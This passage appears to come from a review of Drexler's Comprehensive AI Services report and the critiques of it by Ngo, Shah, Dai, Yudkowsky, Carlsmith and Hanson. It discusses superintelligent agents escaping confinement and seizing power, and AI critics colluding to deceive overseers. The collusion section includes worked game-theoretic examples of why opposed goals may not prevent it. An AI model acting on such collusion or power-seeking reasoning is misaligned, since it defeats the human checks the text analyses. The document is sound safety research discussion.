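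Branwen thought the other half of his case, that learning to act also makes a system better at thinking, was more important. A system that can choose which data to study, which parts of an input to concentrate on and how long to compute will learn more efficiently. Similarly, a statistical trial that stops as soon as its results are clear often needs only a fraction of the subjects that a fixed-size trial would. Branwen added what he called a trivial proof. An agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate, which makes it a tool. So an agent with enough data to learn when to stop acting can match any tool, and can beat it whenever actions help.

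Branwen's essay makes a strong case against AI that only advises, but Drexler's services can also act and make most of the choices that Branwen lists. Both writers cite some of the same kind of evidence, such as algorithms that search for better network designs, which Branwen calls agency and Drexler calls R&D automation. A training service that picks its own data makes many decisions, but it doesn't need a goal that continues after the training run. Shah made roughly this reply when a commenter brought up the essay, although he still expected large gains from removing the boundaries between services.

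Drexler claims that comprehensive services can, by definition, do anything an agent can. Neither this claim nor the trivial proof shows what those abilities would cost to build or how well they would work.

Drexler answers the economic argument in Section 27. He accepts that the need for speed will push people to hand over tactical decisions, such as missile guidance and financial trading. For strategic decisions, he argues, quality matters more than speed, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. A leader in a hurry could scan these and choose by instinct. Ngo replied with the example of a chief executive who can no longer improve on the AI systems' advice. The company then has no reason to keep that person, and the remaining systems may merge into one with a goal like maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this was dangerous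 and considered it more relevant than other threats.

Shah expected human executives to stay for a good while and to use AI advice as he used Google Maps, nearly always following it but checking that it didn't send him down a closed road. Ngo thought this was the same as an AI running the company while a person stood ready to stop it. They disagreed mainly about whether that person would ever have a good reason to stop the AI, and less about speed.

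### What human review would cost

McCluskey's cancer example, in which people check each narrower goal on the way to a cure, allows a rough estimate of this. He gave no calculation for his guess of hours to months, so the figures below are invented to show what that range depends on.

Suppose 300 sub-goals each need two hours of human review, or 600 hours in total. If all the sub-goals are ready at the start, five reviewers can do 120 hours each and finish in 15 eight-hour days. But if each sub-goal depends on the result of the one before, each review has to wait for the previous one to finish. The extra reviewers can't help, so the same 600 hours of review take 75 days, five times as long.

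Whether anyone would skip the review depends on how long the rest of the project takes. If the research takes *W* days and the review adds *R* days, skipping the review makes the project (*W* + *R*)/*W* times as fast.

| Research time without review (invented) | Speed-up from dropping 15 days of review | Speed-up from dropping 75 days of review |
|---|---|---|
| 750 days | 1.02 times | 1.1 times |
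| 75 days | 1.2 times | 2 times |
| 15 days | 2 times | 6 times |

For a project of two or three years, even the slow kind of review adds little delay, and McCluskey is probably right that most people would accept it. But as the AI gets better at research, there is more to gain from removing the human reviewers, even though they work as fast as before. The same thing happens in Branwen's trading example, on a shorter timescale.

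Several things could weaken the incentive in medicine. Experiments on cells and patients take time, so the research may never shrink to 15 days. Law and regulation already require people to oversee clinical work, as Drexler points out in Section 28, so a company can't leave them out. He also regards oversight as part of the job, since developing a cure faster doesn't help if patients would refuse it. And AI tools could direct human attention to the sub-goals most likely to cause trouble. If they cleared 270 of the 300, people could check the other 30 in seven and a half days, even one at a time. But a lot would then depend on whether the tools had cleared the right ones.

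A collection of services with no human reviewers would save the same number of days, so none of this speed comes from putting the services into one agent. The calculation is therefore a bigger problem for Drexler's safety advice, which relies on people checking the work, than for his forecast that services will do the work.

### What would test the claims

McCluskey proposed a test of modularity using self-driving cars. He expected a car's driving software to include more than ten independently trained machine-learning modules if Drexler was broadly right, and fewer than ten if Drexler was wrong about modularity. A quick search gave him no clear answer, so he asked his readers for one. The threshold is fairly arbitrary, and a high count in 2019 would have been consistent with Shah's view, since he expected structured systems to come first. The trend would be better evidence, because Shah's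 view implies that the number of modules should fall as developers get more data and computing power, while Drexler's gives no reason to expect that.

A direct comparison would be better than counting. Developers could give three teams the same broad task, data and computing budget. The first team would train a single network on the whole task, the second would join separately trained parts through connections that people specified, and the third would let the parts learn their own connections. If the second team did worse than both others, that would support Ngo's claim that keeping systems understandable reduces their performance. If the single network also beat the third team, that would support Shah's stronger claim. The teams would have to repeat this on increasingly broad tasks, since Drexler already accepted that end-to-end training works well on narrow ones. They would also have to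 include the cost of testing, repairing and reusing the parts, which is where he expected modular systems to save money.

Companies could test the premises about human review by checking their own records for how long projects wait for approval and how often a reviewer's change improves the result. Long waits with frequent improvements would mean that review slows projects but is worth keeping. If reviewers almost never improved the result, as Branwen says happened in advanced chess, a company would have little commercial reason to keep them, though it might still do so for the rare case in which something goes badly wrong.

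## Would a system of services stay safe?

Even if services could compete with unified agents, they would not necessarily be safe. Drexler accepts that people could use a comprehensive set of services to build a dangerous agent, so his case for safety depends partly on what everyone else has done by the time someone builds one.

### Time to prepare

In Section 32, Drexler describes how the world could live with superintelligent agents that don't share human values. Defenders would begin with a simulated design contest between superintelligent services, in which a red team designs attacks and a blue team designs defences. The simulations would favour the attackers' methods but give the defenders far greater resources, so that the defence could win by a wide margin. The defenders would then build the defences developed in the contest, watch for anyone gathering the physical means to attack,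 and step in early.

All this takes time, and Drexler says that "unopposed preparation" makes strong defences possible. In the comments on Shah's post, Dai asked where the unopposed period would come from. As soon as services were good enough, someone could build an agent from them or hire them to design one. Superintelligent agents would then appear at almost the same time as superintelligent services. Dai pointed out that Drexler had argued only that the services *can* come first.

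Shah answered on Drexler's behalf that nobody would need the agent, since services could do the same tasks, though Shah didn't believe this himself. Dai replied that many people would want the agent for the chance to take over the world before the defences were ready. Shah then suggested that Drexler would say the agent couldn't take over, because it wouldn't be much more capable than the services around it. People might still attempt a takeover with services alone, but Shah thought Drexler was arguing only about accidents, not deliberate misuse.

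Dai didn't think this fitted the text. If agents had no great advantage, ordinary policing and military defence would work as well against them as against people armed with services, and Drexler wouldn't have needed a long section on agents. To Dai, Drexler seemed to expect agents to be a special threat that would arrive late. His best guess was that Drexler expected this because, as Drexler had remarked, AGI requires conceptual breakthroughs and CAIS doesn't. Dai asked if Shah understood the reasoning, and Shah doubted that he would ever be able to say yes with confidence. Shah still thought Drexler saw no great advantage in agents, and had discussed them at such length only to answer the many people who did. Shah's own argument for why agents would arrive late was that it is hard to train a system to pursue long-term goals.

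The exchange ended with two guesses about what Drexler meant, and neither shows that the unopposed period would be safe. Section 31 partly supports Shah's guess. There Drexler uses Bostrom's term "superpower", which an agent has only if its ability in some area substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. In a world full of superintelligent services, an agent wouldn't have a superpower just because it was superintelligent. But defenders would need to have used their services by the time such an agent appeared, and a country that could design a missile shield is not safe until it has built one. Dai's guess is even less reassuring, because services that automate AI research could presumably make the missing breakthroughs too. Drexler writes in Section 29 that comprehensive services could build superintelligent agents "absent imposed constraints", but he doesn't say who would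 impose those constraints in time.

### People as the weak point

Dai's other objection applies even if nobody ever builds an agent. He had written that AI might corrupt people's values by accident and that someone might use it to corrupt them on purpose, two problems he thought researchers neglected. Drexler told him both were critically important, but Dai was disappointed to find only three short paragraphs on such matters in the finished report.

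Dai also disliked Drexler's framing of the subject as a question about what people might choose to do with their new capabilities. He wanted researchers to ask how to design the whole combination of people and AI to minimize the total risk. Machine-learning systems often fail in situations unlike their training data, and Dai thought AI could cause similar failures in people by changing their world quickly. Every service might do exactly what its clients asked while the clients became worse at judging what to ask for. He also worried that developers would take the model as permission to stop thinking about these risks, since someone who builds a single service can say that others would have built it anyway and that somebody else is responsible for how it is used.

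Shah was more hopeful, because he thought services could help with these problems as well. CAIS already relied on services for testing and monitoring. People could add others to tell them how disruptive a technology will be, whether a plan closes off later choices, or where they have blind spots. Dai doubted that anyone could build such services from narrow AI, and he didn't know how people would tell whether to trust the answers even if someone did.

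Shah then compared CAIS to a tree of questions. A client's question sits at the top, services answer the smaller questions below it, and people can ask harder questions at the top as the services improve. Dai used this picture to restate his worry. The services people most need for safety might appear only fairly high in the tree, or outside it altogether, and limiting access to the services lower down would be hard in the meantime. Shah said this seemed right and that he didn't think anyone was arguing against it. This was a large concession, because it means bounded services could still arrive in a dangerous order.

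Drexler has a more precise answer to one part of the problem, which is manipulative advice. In Section 25, Drexler compares two ways to train an adviser. Suppose the client adopts a piece of advice with probability *p*, the advice is worth *V* if adopted, and rejected advice is worth nothing. An adviser trained to produce results maximises

*p* · *V*,

so it can improve its score by raising *p*, for example by hiding a risk. An adviser trained on results *given that the client adopts the advice* maximises *V* alone and gains nothing by persuading anyone. To take invented numbers, a candid plan worth 10 that half of clients would accept scores 5 on the first measure, and a flattering plan worth 7 that nine in ten would accept scores 6.3. The first adviser would offer the flattering plan and the second would offer the candid one.

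This works for a single adviser, but customers also choose between advisers, and Drexler admits that this competition can reward a high *p* whatever the training objective was. He expects that effective countermeasures will also need AI that influences large audiences. From Dai's point of view that is hardly reassuring, since both the advisers and the countermeasures would put pressure on people's judgement.

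### The service that runs the others

Ngo and Drexler disagreed about whether developers could divide up the job of coordinating services and still compete. Coordination also raises a safety question. In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo accepted that developers could train many services to be bounded and short-sighted, but he was much less sure they could do the same with the overseer that would combine them, since it might have to keep running for as long as its plans took to carry out.

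If the overseer had goals of its own, it could use the other services together to pursue them, even though each service was limited. Ngo assumed that for most complex tasks, some combination of services would do well, since otherwise developers would choose another approach. Some combination would then probably also do well at whatever the overseer wanted.

Drexler's reply has to be pieced together. It starts by distinguishing how far ahead a plan looks from how long the planner runs. He told Shah that flexible optimisation for a bounded task seemed simply useful, whatever the planning horizon or breadth of knowledge. For example, a service could draw up a twenty-year transport plan in an afternoon and then stop. In Section 27, Drexler describes such services offering several options for people to choose from, and he notes that people can revise a long-term strategy as circumstances change.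 In Section 28, he divides the coordination of cancer research much as existing institutions do. Some systems would suggest projects and others would assess them, while regulators, doctors and patients would keep their roles. He finds it difficult to imagine developers treating all of this as one task for a single system to learn.

That is a good answer for drawing up plans, but a long-term plan still takes a long time to carry out. A chain of short-lived managers could do the work, each reading the last one's notes. The notes would preserve the objective, so the chain might behave much like a single long-lived manager. People could reserve the right to change the objective, though this brings back the question of whether they would use that right well. Drexler doesn't claim that every such arrangement is safe. In Section 21 he warns of enormous risks from autonomous corporations that apply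 broad knowledge to unconstrained profit maximisation.

### Goals that nobody intended

Shah worried that even if developers gave a system only a bounded task, training might produce an inner optimiser, a system that searches for ways to reach some goal of its own. Training keeps whatever performs well, and such a system could perform well for as long as its goal led to the same behaviour as the developers' goal.

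Shah thought that Drexler's separation of learning from use didn't address this concern. Developers can stop adjusting a system once they have trained it, but its behaviour may still change if it learns or plans while it works. For example, they may have trained it to pick up new tasks, or it may be able to use an external memory for planning.

Drexler's main argument, in Section 26, is that activities unrelated to a system's task use up resources, so training and selection will tend to remove them. As Shah explained it, a system that looked for strange ways to reach its goals, such as breaking out of its confinement, would typically find none and would lose out to one that focused on the task. A commenter on Shah's post disagreed, saying that breaking out was easy and that alignment is hard partly because people can't predict the escape routes. The efficiency argument is also weakest in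 the case Shah had in mind, where searching for ways to reach a goal helps with the task. After his emails with Drexler, Shah still didn't know what Drexler thought about inner optimisers.

Drexler comes closest to the problem in Section 30, where he imagines that developers are about to build opaque systems that can improve AI and might have dangerous goals. He suggests that they go back to saved copies of earlier, harmless systems and repeat the development differently. Diverse systems would compete to design a "learning kernel", a compact program that can learn many tasks but starts out knowing almost nothing about the world. In symbols, developers would look for the kernel *k* with the lowest value of

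*a* · *L*(*k*) + *b* · *R*(*k*),

where *L* is the length of the program in bits, *R* is the resources it uses as it learns, and the weights *a* and *b* put most of the emphasis on length. A kernel qualifies only if it can learn a broad set of test tasks well enough. Facts about geography, history or human beings take up space, so competition for short programs would remove them, along with any plausible basis for plans against people. Developers would then train the clean kernel on the tasks they wanted.

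The proposal would help if the danger were that one AI system passes its knowledge or plans to the next. It would help less with goals that appear later, when the kernel learns about the world again. Drexler also lets untrusted systems do the designing, so he needs some assurance that they won't cooperate to hide something in the kernel. He cites his argument about collusion in Section 20 for this.

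### Soares and "Imaginary Eric"

In July 2022, Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), reviewed a series of research plans in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. He explained why he thought most of them avoided the central difficulty. He expected AI to take a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but whatever had kept it aligned doesn't carry over to them.

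He objects that splitting AI into services will fail in one of two ways. Either the separate systems lack the core of intelligence and are too weak to matter, or one of them has enough general intelligence to pose the whole alignment problem by itself. He saw the plan as an attempt to dodge the problem by having people and narrow AI do whatever was needed to end the danger.

The objection appears in a dialogue that Soares wrote, and at least one later discussion presented his lines as a reply to Drexler. Drexler's side is Soares's own paraphrase, given to a character called "Imaginary Eric". Soares warned readers that his imaginary speakers were not the real people and that he was probably misunderstanding their proposals in important ways. One commenter said they would have been embarrassed to publish criticism of imaginary paraphrases without quoting what the researchers had written. Imaginary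 Eric gives a recognisable outline of bounded services but never mentions that the services could criticise and check one another.

Soares said he was sharing his thinking rather than making a full argument. The first half of his objection resembles Ngo's dilemma about competitiveness. When his editor, Rob Bensinger, asked about a related Drexler proposal, Soares added that systems without such divisions would start improving rapidly and end the world before people with divided systems could save it. Dai had raised the same timing problem three years earlier.

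Drexler later replied that Soares had confused the services model with the argument about collusion. In that argument, Drexler assumed no limit on intelligence and claimed only that collusion among superintelligent systems would be fragile under conditions that are quite natural to create. He can therefore accept the second half of Soares's objection, at least in part. One service might well be intelligent enough to be dangerous, as long as others of similar ability were checking it. Drexler expects those others to exist because developers can use the same technology to train many different systems (Section 33). The reply would not help if one system got far ahead of the rest.

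### Keeping AI systems from colluding

Many researchers had dismissed the idea of using AI systems to check one another because they expected the systems to collude, secretly cooperating against the people relying on them. In Section 20, Drexler accepts that each system may be untrustworthy and looks for arrangements in which joint deception would fail. He posted a revised version in 2022. A later adaptation, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, considers in game-theoretic terms what would make collusion a losing strategy for even the most self-interested superintelligent AI.

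Drexler lists conditions that help collusion and contrasting conditions that disrupt it.

| | Collusion is easier | Collusion is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| If one system defects | The others can carry on | The deception fails |
| Histories and objectives | Similar | Different or opposed |
| Communication (added in 2022) | Free | Only through limited channels |
| Decisions | Repeated, and visible to all | Made once, and mostly hidden |
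| Knowledge of the situation | Shared | Not shared |

He thinks that developers have practical reasons to choose the harder conditions anyway. They get better answers if several different systems suggest solutions, and they catch more bad answers if several different critics examine them. Any one critic might be enough to expose a deception. Developers can also start a fresh copy of a fixed system for each problem, so that it has no memory of earlier ones, and give it only the information it needs. (Drexler's later open agency model uses a similar division of roles.)

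Differences between critics matter because they make it less likely that every critic will go along with a deception. Suppose a deception works only if all *n* critics keep quiet, and each does so with probability *q*, independently of the others. The deception then works with probability *q*ⁿ, which for *q* = 0.9 is about 12% with 20 critics and about 0.5% with 50. But if the critics are copies that always decide alike, the probability stays at 90% however many there are.

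A reader of the 2022 version objected that copies of one model might have no reason to betray each other, and that even different language models learn from much of the same text. Drexler answered that for some purposes designers must count all the copies as a single source of information. They could also keep the systems from sharing a clock, which would make it harder for them to coordinate, or rerun a system from a saved state to see how it behaves under different conditions.

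The same reader doubted that anyone could restrict communication between models that work over the internet. Drexler replied that flawed security might leave some channels open, but that restricting communication was only one of six conditions. If developers failed to isolate the systems, they would have to rely on the other conditions, such as giving critics opposed jobs.

Yudkowsky doubted that giving AI systems opposed jobs would be enough to stop them from cooperating. If twenty systems much smarter than people could all do better by cooperating, he thought it arrogant to think people could make them defect. The systems wouldn't need to share goals, since each could work out how the others were likely to think and cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in return. They would have nothing to gain from cooperating only if their goals were exactly opposite, or in some equally unusual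 case.

Another commenter worked through an example of this. Suppose each of two AI systems wants to control the future. Control is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the loser, and both get 0 if people shut them down. If they work together against people and then toss a coin for control, each can expect 0.5, so neither wants to expose the other. If the other system's victory were instead worth −1, the coin toss would be worth

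0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · (−1) = 0,

which is no better than being shut down. Ordinary rivalry therefore doesn't prevent collusion.

Much therefore depends on the systems' goals. A critic whose only goal is to find flaws in the plan in front of it gains nothing from controlling the future and has every reason to expose the plan. A critic with a hidden long-term goal, of the kind Shah worried about, could be in the commenter's first situation no matter how its developers had scored its work. Against such a critic, Drexler would have to rely much more on the number of systems, their lack of memory and the limits on their communication.

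Drexler told Yudkowsky that anyone who wanted to dismiss the whole approach needed something like a theorem, not general remarks about smart entities. He claimed that some arrangements prevent collusion, and showing that a different arrangement fails can't refute that. This is logically correct, but the reader who asked about copies pointed out that researchers also have to decide which approaches are most promising, and for that they need to know how likely failure is. The title of Section 20 also claims more than Drexler's logical point, since it says that collusion can "readily" be avoided.

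Yudkowsky was willing to believe that relatively weak systems might fail to cooperate, but asked what people would do with them to stop stronger systems from destroying the world six months later. Drexler answered that systems Yudkowsky would call weak could still be excellent at bounded design and planning, and that defenders could use them to build strong physical defences while they could still act first. Another commenter agreed that such systems would be capable enough, but expected less careful researchers to build an integrated system first. He guessed that other developers would need at least a hundred times the resources going into integrated systems to finish first.

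## How have surveys and later analyses of AI risk treated the report?

Writers who surveyed AI risk over the next few years used Drexler's report mainly to discuss whether developers have reason to build services or integrated systems, which largely determines where they put their resources. These writers treated CAIS either as one possible future among several or as an objection that anyone making the case for catastrophe had to answer.

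### One report, five questions

On 15 August 2019, seven months after the report came out, Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah posted *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* on LessWrong. They drew a diagram of questions that divide alignment researchers, with arrows showing how an answer to one question bears on others. They included CAIS in the diagram, which they limited to ideas that someone had explained well enough for them to find plausible.

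They list Drexler's report as reading for five of the questions. They don't say how he would answer, but his answers are fairly clear from the report.

| Question in the diagram | Drexler's answer |
|---|---|
| Will the first AGI behave most like a unitary, unbounded, goal-directed agent? | No |
| Do such agents have a worthwhile advantage over other superintelligent systems? | No |
| With equal resources, does a collection of modular systems outperform one integrated system? | Broadly yes |
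| Will AI continue to lack lasting goals that span many domains, as R&D automation grows and services become superintelligent? | Yes |
| Is one self-improving system more likely than R&D automation spread across many? | No |

Splitting the report up like this makes partial agreement easier to see. Cottier and Shah mention people who think a CAIS-like future is probable but still expect an incentive to build agents, which is close to what Ngo and Shah himself had written that January. Cottier and Shah also define AGI as a system that at least matches any human at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks, and say it need not be an agent. Drexler had wanted people to separate ability from agency in this way.

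Cottier and Shah are more critical of Drexler's evidence. He had cited the division of labour between chemists and accountants, but they note that people may specialise merely because their brains are small. If so, the human economy is a poor guide to machines that can have much more capacity. They add that separate systems probably lose more than a single system through sharing information and through principal-agent problems, where whoever does the work has different aims from whoever ordered it.

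They also argue for services on grounds that Drexler hadn't relied on. Even if an agent would be more efficient, it might be too risky or too difficult to build, and people might do better to settle for something like CAIS. Here they give up his claim that developers would lose nothing by choosing services. The new argument is easier to defend as advice, but it makes his forecast less likely, since some developers will accept the risk.

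Cottier and Shah thought a lot depended on whether the first AGI would be an agent. If it is, its failures may be very hard to notice in advance, and researchers may need something close to proof that it is aligned before turning it on. If it isn't, they are more likely to be able to correct mistakes as they go. CAIS therefore affects which research is worth doing, even for researchers with no interest in building services.

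The diagram has a separate question about whether agents might develop by accident from something else that people or AI systems build. Drexler's report is not on the reading list for that question, which fits Shah's earlier uncertainty about what Drexler thought of inner optimisers. A commenter pointed out that the diagram covered accidents but not misuse, so it omitted much of what worried Drexler in his chapter on risks. The authors thanked Drexler, among others, for comments on drafts.

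### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) to set out the case that AI could cause a catastrophe as a complete argument with a probability for every step. He names Drexler among the writers whose objections and reframings he was trying to take into account.

The argument concerns what he calls APS systems, which have three properties:

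- **Advanced capability:** the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy.
- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** its model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

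Each premise is about the period up to 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. The last column applies Drexler's arguments to the premises, which Carlsmith doesn't do in this form.

| Premise | Probability | Where CAIS would object |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable | 65% | No objection; Drexler accepts that agents are possible |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | Services can do the same work |
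| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | Bounded tasks give little reason to seek power, and developers can test parts separately |
| 4. Some APS systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Other AI systems check their plans |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | Defenders have used services to prepare |
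| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | No objection |

Multiplying the six gives about 5%. (In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.)

CAIS would weaken the argument most at premise 2. Halving the probability of that premise would halve the total, to about 2.6%, if the other numbers stayed the same, but they probably wouldn't. In an appendix, Carlsmith gives a shorter version of the argument with no separate premise about incentives. He lowers the figure for premise 3 from 40% to 35% in that version because a dangerous system is less likely to look attractive if nobody has a strong incentive to build it. Someone whom Drexler had convinced about incentives should therefore give premise 3 a lower probability too.

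### A weaker kind of agent

Carlsmith also made the argument less vulnerable to Drexler's objections by assuming a much less demanding kind of agent than the one Drexler had attacked. An APS system doesn't need long-term goals or the ability to modify itself. It can plan only when given a task and have no objectives otherwise. It can also consist of many interacting systems, none of which plans this way on its own. Carlsmith says he wrote several of these clarifications partly in response to Drexler, and he notes that many of Drexler's arguments against the value of agents concern self-improving or unbounded ones.

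The two categories therefore overlap. Carlsmith counts some self-driving cars as agentic planners, though they don't understand enough about the world to be strategically aware, and Drexler counts them as services. A much more capable service that did understand its strategic position could be an APS system while doing only what a client asked for.

Carlsmith's main example is a company that wants to automate its chief executive's long-term planning. One system generates plans and another predicts how much each would earn. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would call the plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks it into tasks for further systems. No single system is trying to make the company money within the law, but together they plan towards that goal, as they were designed to. Carlsmith got the example from the researcher Ben Garfinkel and notes that Drexler's report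 has similar ones. Drexler used such designs to argue that agents are unnecessary, but Carlsmith argues that the combined system can itself be an agent.

Even if some of the systems oppose each other, as Drexler recommended, this seems right, though incomplete. Departments in a company compete for money, but the company can still pursue a strategy. Whether a particular collection of systems acts as an agent depends on how people have organised it.

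The automated chief executive isn't necessarily as dangerous as a unified one. Its objective is spread across parts that people can inspect, and someone can read a plan before the fourth system divides it up. It could still go wrong if the third system predicts the judges badly and the plan generator finds plans that exploit the mistake, which is the ordinary problem of optimising for a stand-in instead of what people want. An unintended goal would have to arise in one of the parts, or from the way they interact, and then get past the others. So the example weakens Drexler's view of incentives more than his view of safety.

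Carlsmith grants that modular designs let people do some of the work, including oversight. But like Branwen, he expects pressure to automate those steps, and he refers readers to Drexler's Section 24 for the opposing view. He also notes that it may not matter whether a person or a machine performs a step that doesn't meaningfully constrain what the whole system does.

### How much of the 20% belongs to services?

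Carlsmith leaves a 20% chance that premise 2 is false, which he attributes mainly to the possibility that planning and strategic awareness are less useful than they seem. Collections of modular, specialised systems might do most of the work without together amounting to an APS system, or neural networks might do it without being agents in the relevant sense. CAIS is closest to the modular case, but the 20% covers other cases too, so it is not his probability for CAIS.

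Carlsmith expects systems that aren't APS systems to play a key part in the economy whatever happens, and perhaps to help manage the dangerous ones. He counts premise 2 as false only if such systems are "basically the only game in town", so his probability that it is false is also not his probability that services will matter. Premise 2 could still be true even if Drexler's forecast is right about most AI systems.

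They differ partly because of what Carlsmith means by an incentive. Suppose people want tables, and the cheapest tables are made from flammable wood. Carlsmith would say there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even if buyers would pay just as much for fireproof ones. Similarly, developers might want only a good research assistant but end up with an agent because that is what the available training methods produce. He describes one way this could happen, in which developers train agents to understand the world broadly and then adapt them to particular jobs, especially jobs with little training data. He credits Ngo with suggesting this in conversation.

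Drexler's claim that services can do whatever an agent can doesn't address this, because it leaves out cost. Carlsmith nevertheless puts most weight on the usefulness of agents, and says he would be substantially comforted to learn that they weren't uniquely useful. He is also wary of assuming that a task requires an ability because humans use it for that task, which he thinks has often led people to wrong predictions about AI. Drexler's complaint about the mind-shaped slot is similar.

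### Services as a safety measure

Carlsmith returns to specialisation in his discussion of premise 3, where he cites Drexler on its value. Here he assumes that people *are* building APS systems and asks how they could make them less dangerous. A system that is very good at one kind of science but bad at hacking, persuasion and military strategy seems about as useful for curing cancer as one that is good at all of these, and much less of a threat.

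Using an example from Garfinkel, he notes that the torch and camera in a phone are worse than the best separate ones, but people carry the phone because one device is more convenient than several. General systems can be convenient in a similar way, since they can adapt when a task changes and a client doesn't have to coordinate separate assistants for email and travel. Specialised systems can also be dangerous by themselves. One that is good only at breaking into computers and copying itself could spread widely.

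Carlsmith treats short-term objectives, which he calls "something akin to" Drexler's boundedness, in much the same way. He argues that a system with such objectives has less use for power that would only help it later. But companies and governments have long-term aims they will want to automate, and training on tasks with many steps may produce long-term objectives that no one intended. Any method that works by limiting what a system can do also has to withstand the pressure to build more capable ones.

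Two of Carlsmith's remarks about later stages are more of a problem for Drexler's view. Carlsmith thinks people might contain a series of growing failures if they had time to learn from each one, but that automated AI development, for example, could take that time away. Drexler's model starts from this automation of R&D. Carlsmith also warns that a misaligned system might benefit from a highly automated economy because it could use the infrastructure without depending on people to run it. Drexler had expected a world full of advanced services to leave a rogue agent with less of an advantage. Both effects could be real, and which one is larger would depend on how well defenders had secured the services.

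Later writers have used Carlsmith's argument as a template. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) has an appendix that matches its own claims to his premises, which it describes as closely related but not identical. One of its claims is that *some* capable, misaligned systems will seek power to achieve their goals. This is hard to refute with a forecast about what most AI will be like, so Drexler's better reply would be about containing such systems.

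### How many researchers agree with Drexler?

Nobody appears to have published a poll asking alignment researchers whether they expect a services future. The best-known forecasts are about other questions. Carlsmith cites a 2017 survey in which AI experts estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A collection of services could meet that description as well as a single agent could. LessWrong users who made predictions about AGI in November 2020 used a definition that was much like Cottier and Shah's but included the word "unified", which seems to exclude CAIS.

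The results of such a poll would depend heavily on its wording. In the 2017 survey, the experts' median probability that machines would do every task better than humans by 2066 was above 30% or above 50%, depending on how the researchers asked. The median for full automation of labour by the same year was 3% or 10%, again depending on the question. A single question about whether someone "accepts CAIS" would probably be worse, since the report's first readers had each accepted different parts of it. Cottier and Shah's five questions would be a better start.

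For now, people can judge support for the model only from what individual researchers have written. Citations are a poor substitute because they can point to disagreement. Carlsmith cites the report in at least six footnotes, and two of them refer readers to it for views that disagree with what he has just said. Encyclopedia entries and yearly reviews of the field mostly describe the model without taking a side.

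The writings aren't independent of each other either. Shah wrote the best-known summary, co-wrote the 2019 diagram and commented on Carlsmith's drafts. Ngo and Garfinkel gave feedback on both works. Carlsmith says that the people he talks to most about these issues are heavily selected for being worried about them, and he expects this to affect his thinking in ways that are hard to correct. Something similar is probably true of most people who have written about Drexler's report at any length.

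## Does economics favour many small services or a few large systems?

Robin Hanson, an economist outside this circle, thinks AI risk gets far too much of the attention people give to the future. He had been arguing about it with Yudkowsky for over a decade when he posted *How Lumpy AI Services?* on 14 February 2019. The post treated the dispute between Drexler and his critics as a version of an old question in economics about how much work one organisation should do for itself.

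Hanson began with Marx and Engels, who expected capitalism to leave each industry with one dominant monopolist, and these monopolists to merge into a few firms that ran everything. According to Hanson, most scholars today don't think unregulated firms would become huge, though many people still find the idea plausible. He thought the critics of CAIS were making much the same prediction about AI as Marx and Engels had made about capitalism.

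### Two kinds of lumpiness

Hanson calls something lumpy if it comes in a few large pieces instead of many small ones. His earlier arguments with Yudkowsky were about lumpy innovation. In the scenario they called "foom", one small AI project improves itself so quickly that it overtakes everybody else, which requires a very large lump of innovation in one place. Hanson thought such lumps were rare, and gave some evidence in a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. In every field, the most cited academic papers receive only a small fraction of all citations. The best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800 on, and the biggest jumps made up little of the total improvement.

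Hanson found a similar argument in Drexler's report, but about lumpy tasks. A service is safer if its job is so narrow that taking over the world wouldn't help it much with that job, so safety depends on how many tasks one system has to perform. Lumpy tasks and lumpy innovation can each occur without the other. A company could build one enormous general system through thousands of small improvements, without foom. A sudden discovery could also improve ten thousand narrow services without joining any of them together. Someone who agrees with Hanson about foom can therefore still reject CAIS.

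But Hanson thought the two were related. He told AI Impacts that in industry and education, most of the value of people's tools comes from the many specific ones and little from the most general. If each innovation improves one tool by some percentage, most innovations will have small effects, because most tools matter little by themselves. He expected intelligence to work the same way. He said he could change his mind if he saw large innovations that greatly improved a system's performance. The researcher Matthew Barnett later argued that foundation models are one large lump.

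### Why firms make some things and buy others

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist. Prices coordinate production in a market, but managers direct it inside a firm. If prices always worked better, people trading as freelancers would outcompete firms. Coase answered that using a market has costs. A buyer has to find a supplier, agree on terms and check the result, and a firm can sometimes avoid these costs by doing the work itself.

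Oliver Williamson developed this into transaction cost economics. In the published text of his Nobel lecture, Williamson (2018) says that Coase's puzzle drew him into the subject, and that he made progress on it in a 1971 paper about firms that take over their suppliers' work. A typical case is a supplier that has to build a machine to make parts for a single customer. Once the supplier has paid for the machine, the customer can demand a lower price, because nobody else needs those parts. A supplier that expects this may refuse to build the machine, so the customer may do better to make the parts itself. The problem doesn't arise with ordinary screws, because the supplier can sell them to other customers.

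Conversely, Williamson asked in *The limits of firms* (2014) what stops one large firm from matching a group of small ones at every task and beating them at some. The large firm could leave each division alone and interfere only when that would bring a net gain, which Williamson called selective intervention. If this were possible, a single firm would run the whole economy, as Foss (2006) explains in *Is Selective Intervention Really “Impossible”?*. According to Klein (2006), in *Another Cost of Selective Intervention*, Williamson's answer was that senior managers can't credibly promise to leave the divisions alone. A division that expects head office to take its profits or change its plans has less reason to do well.

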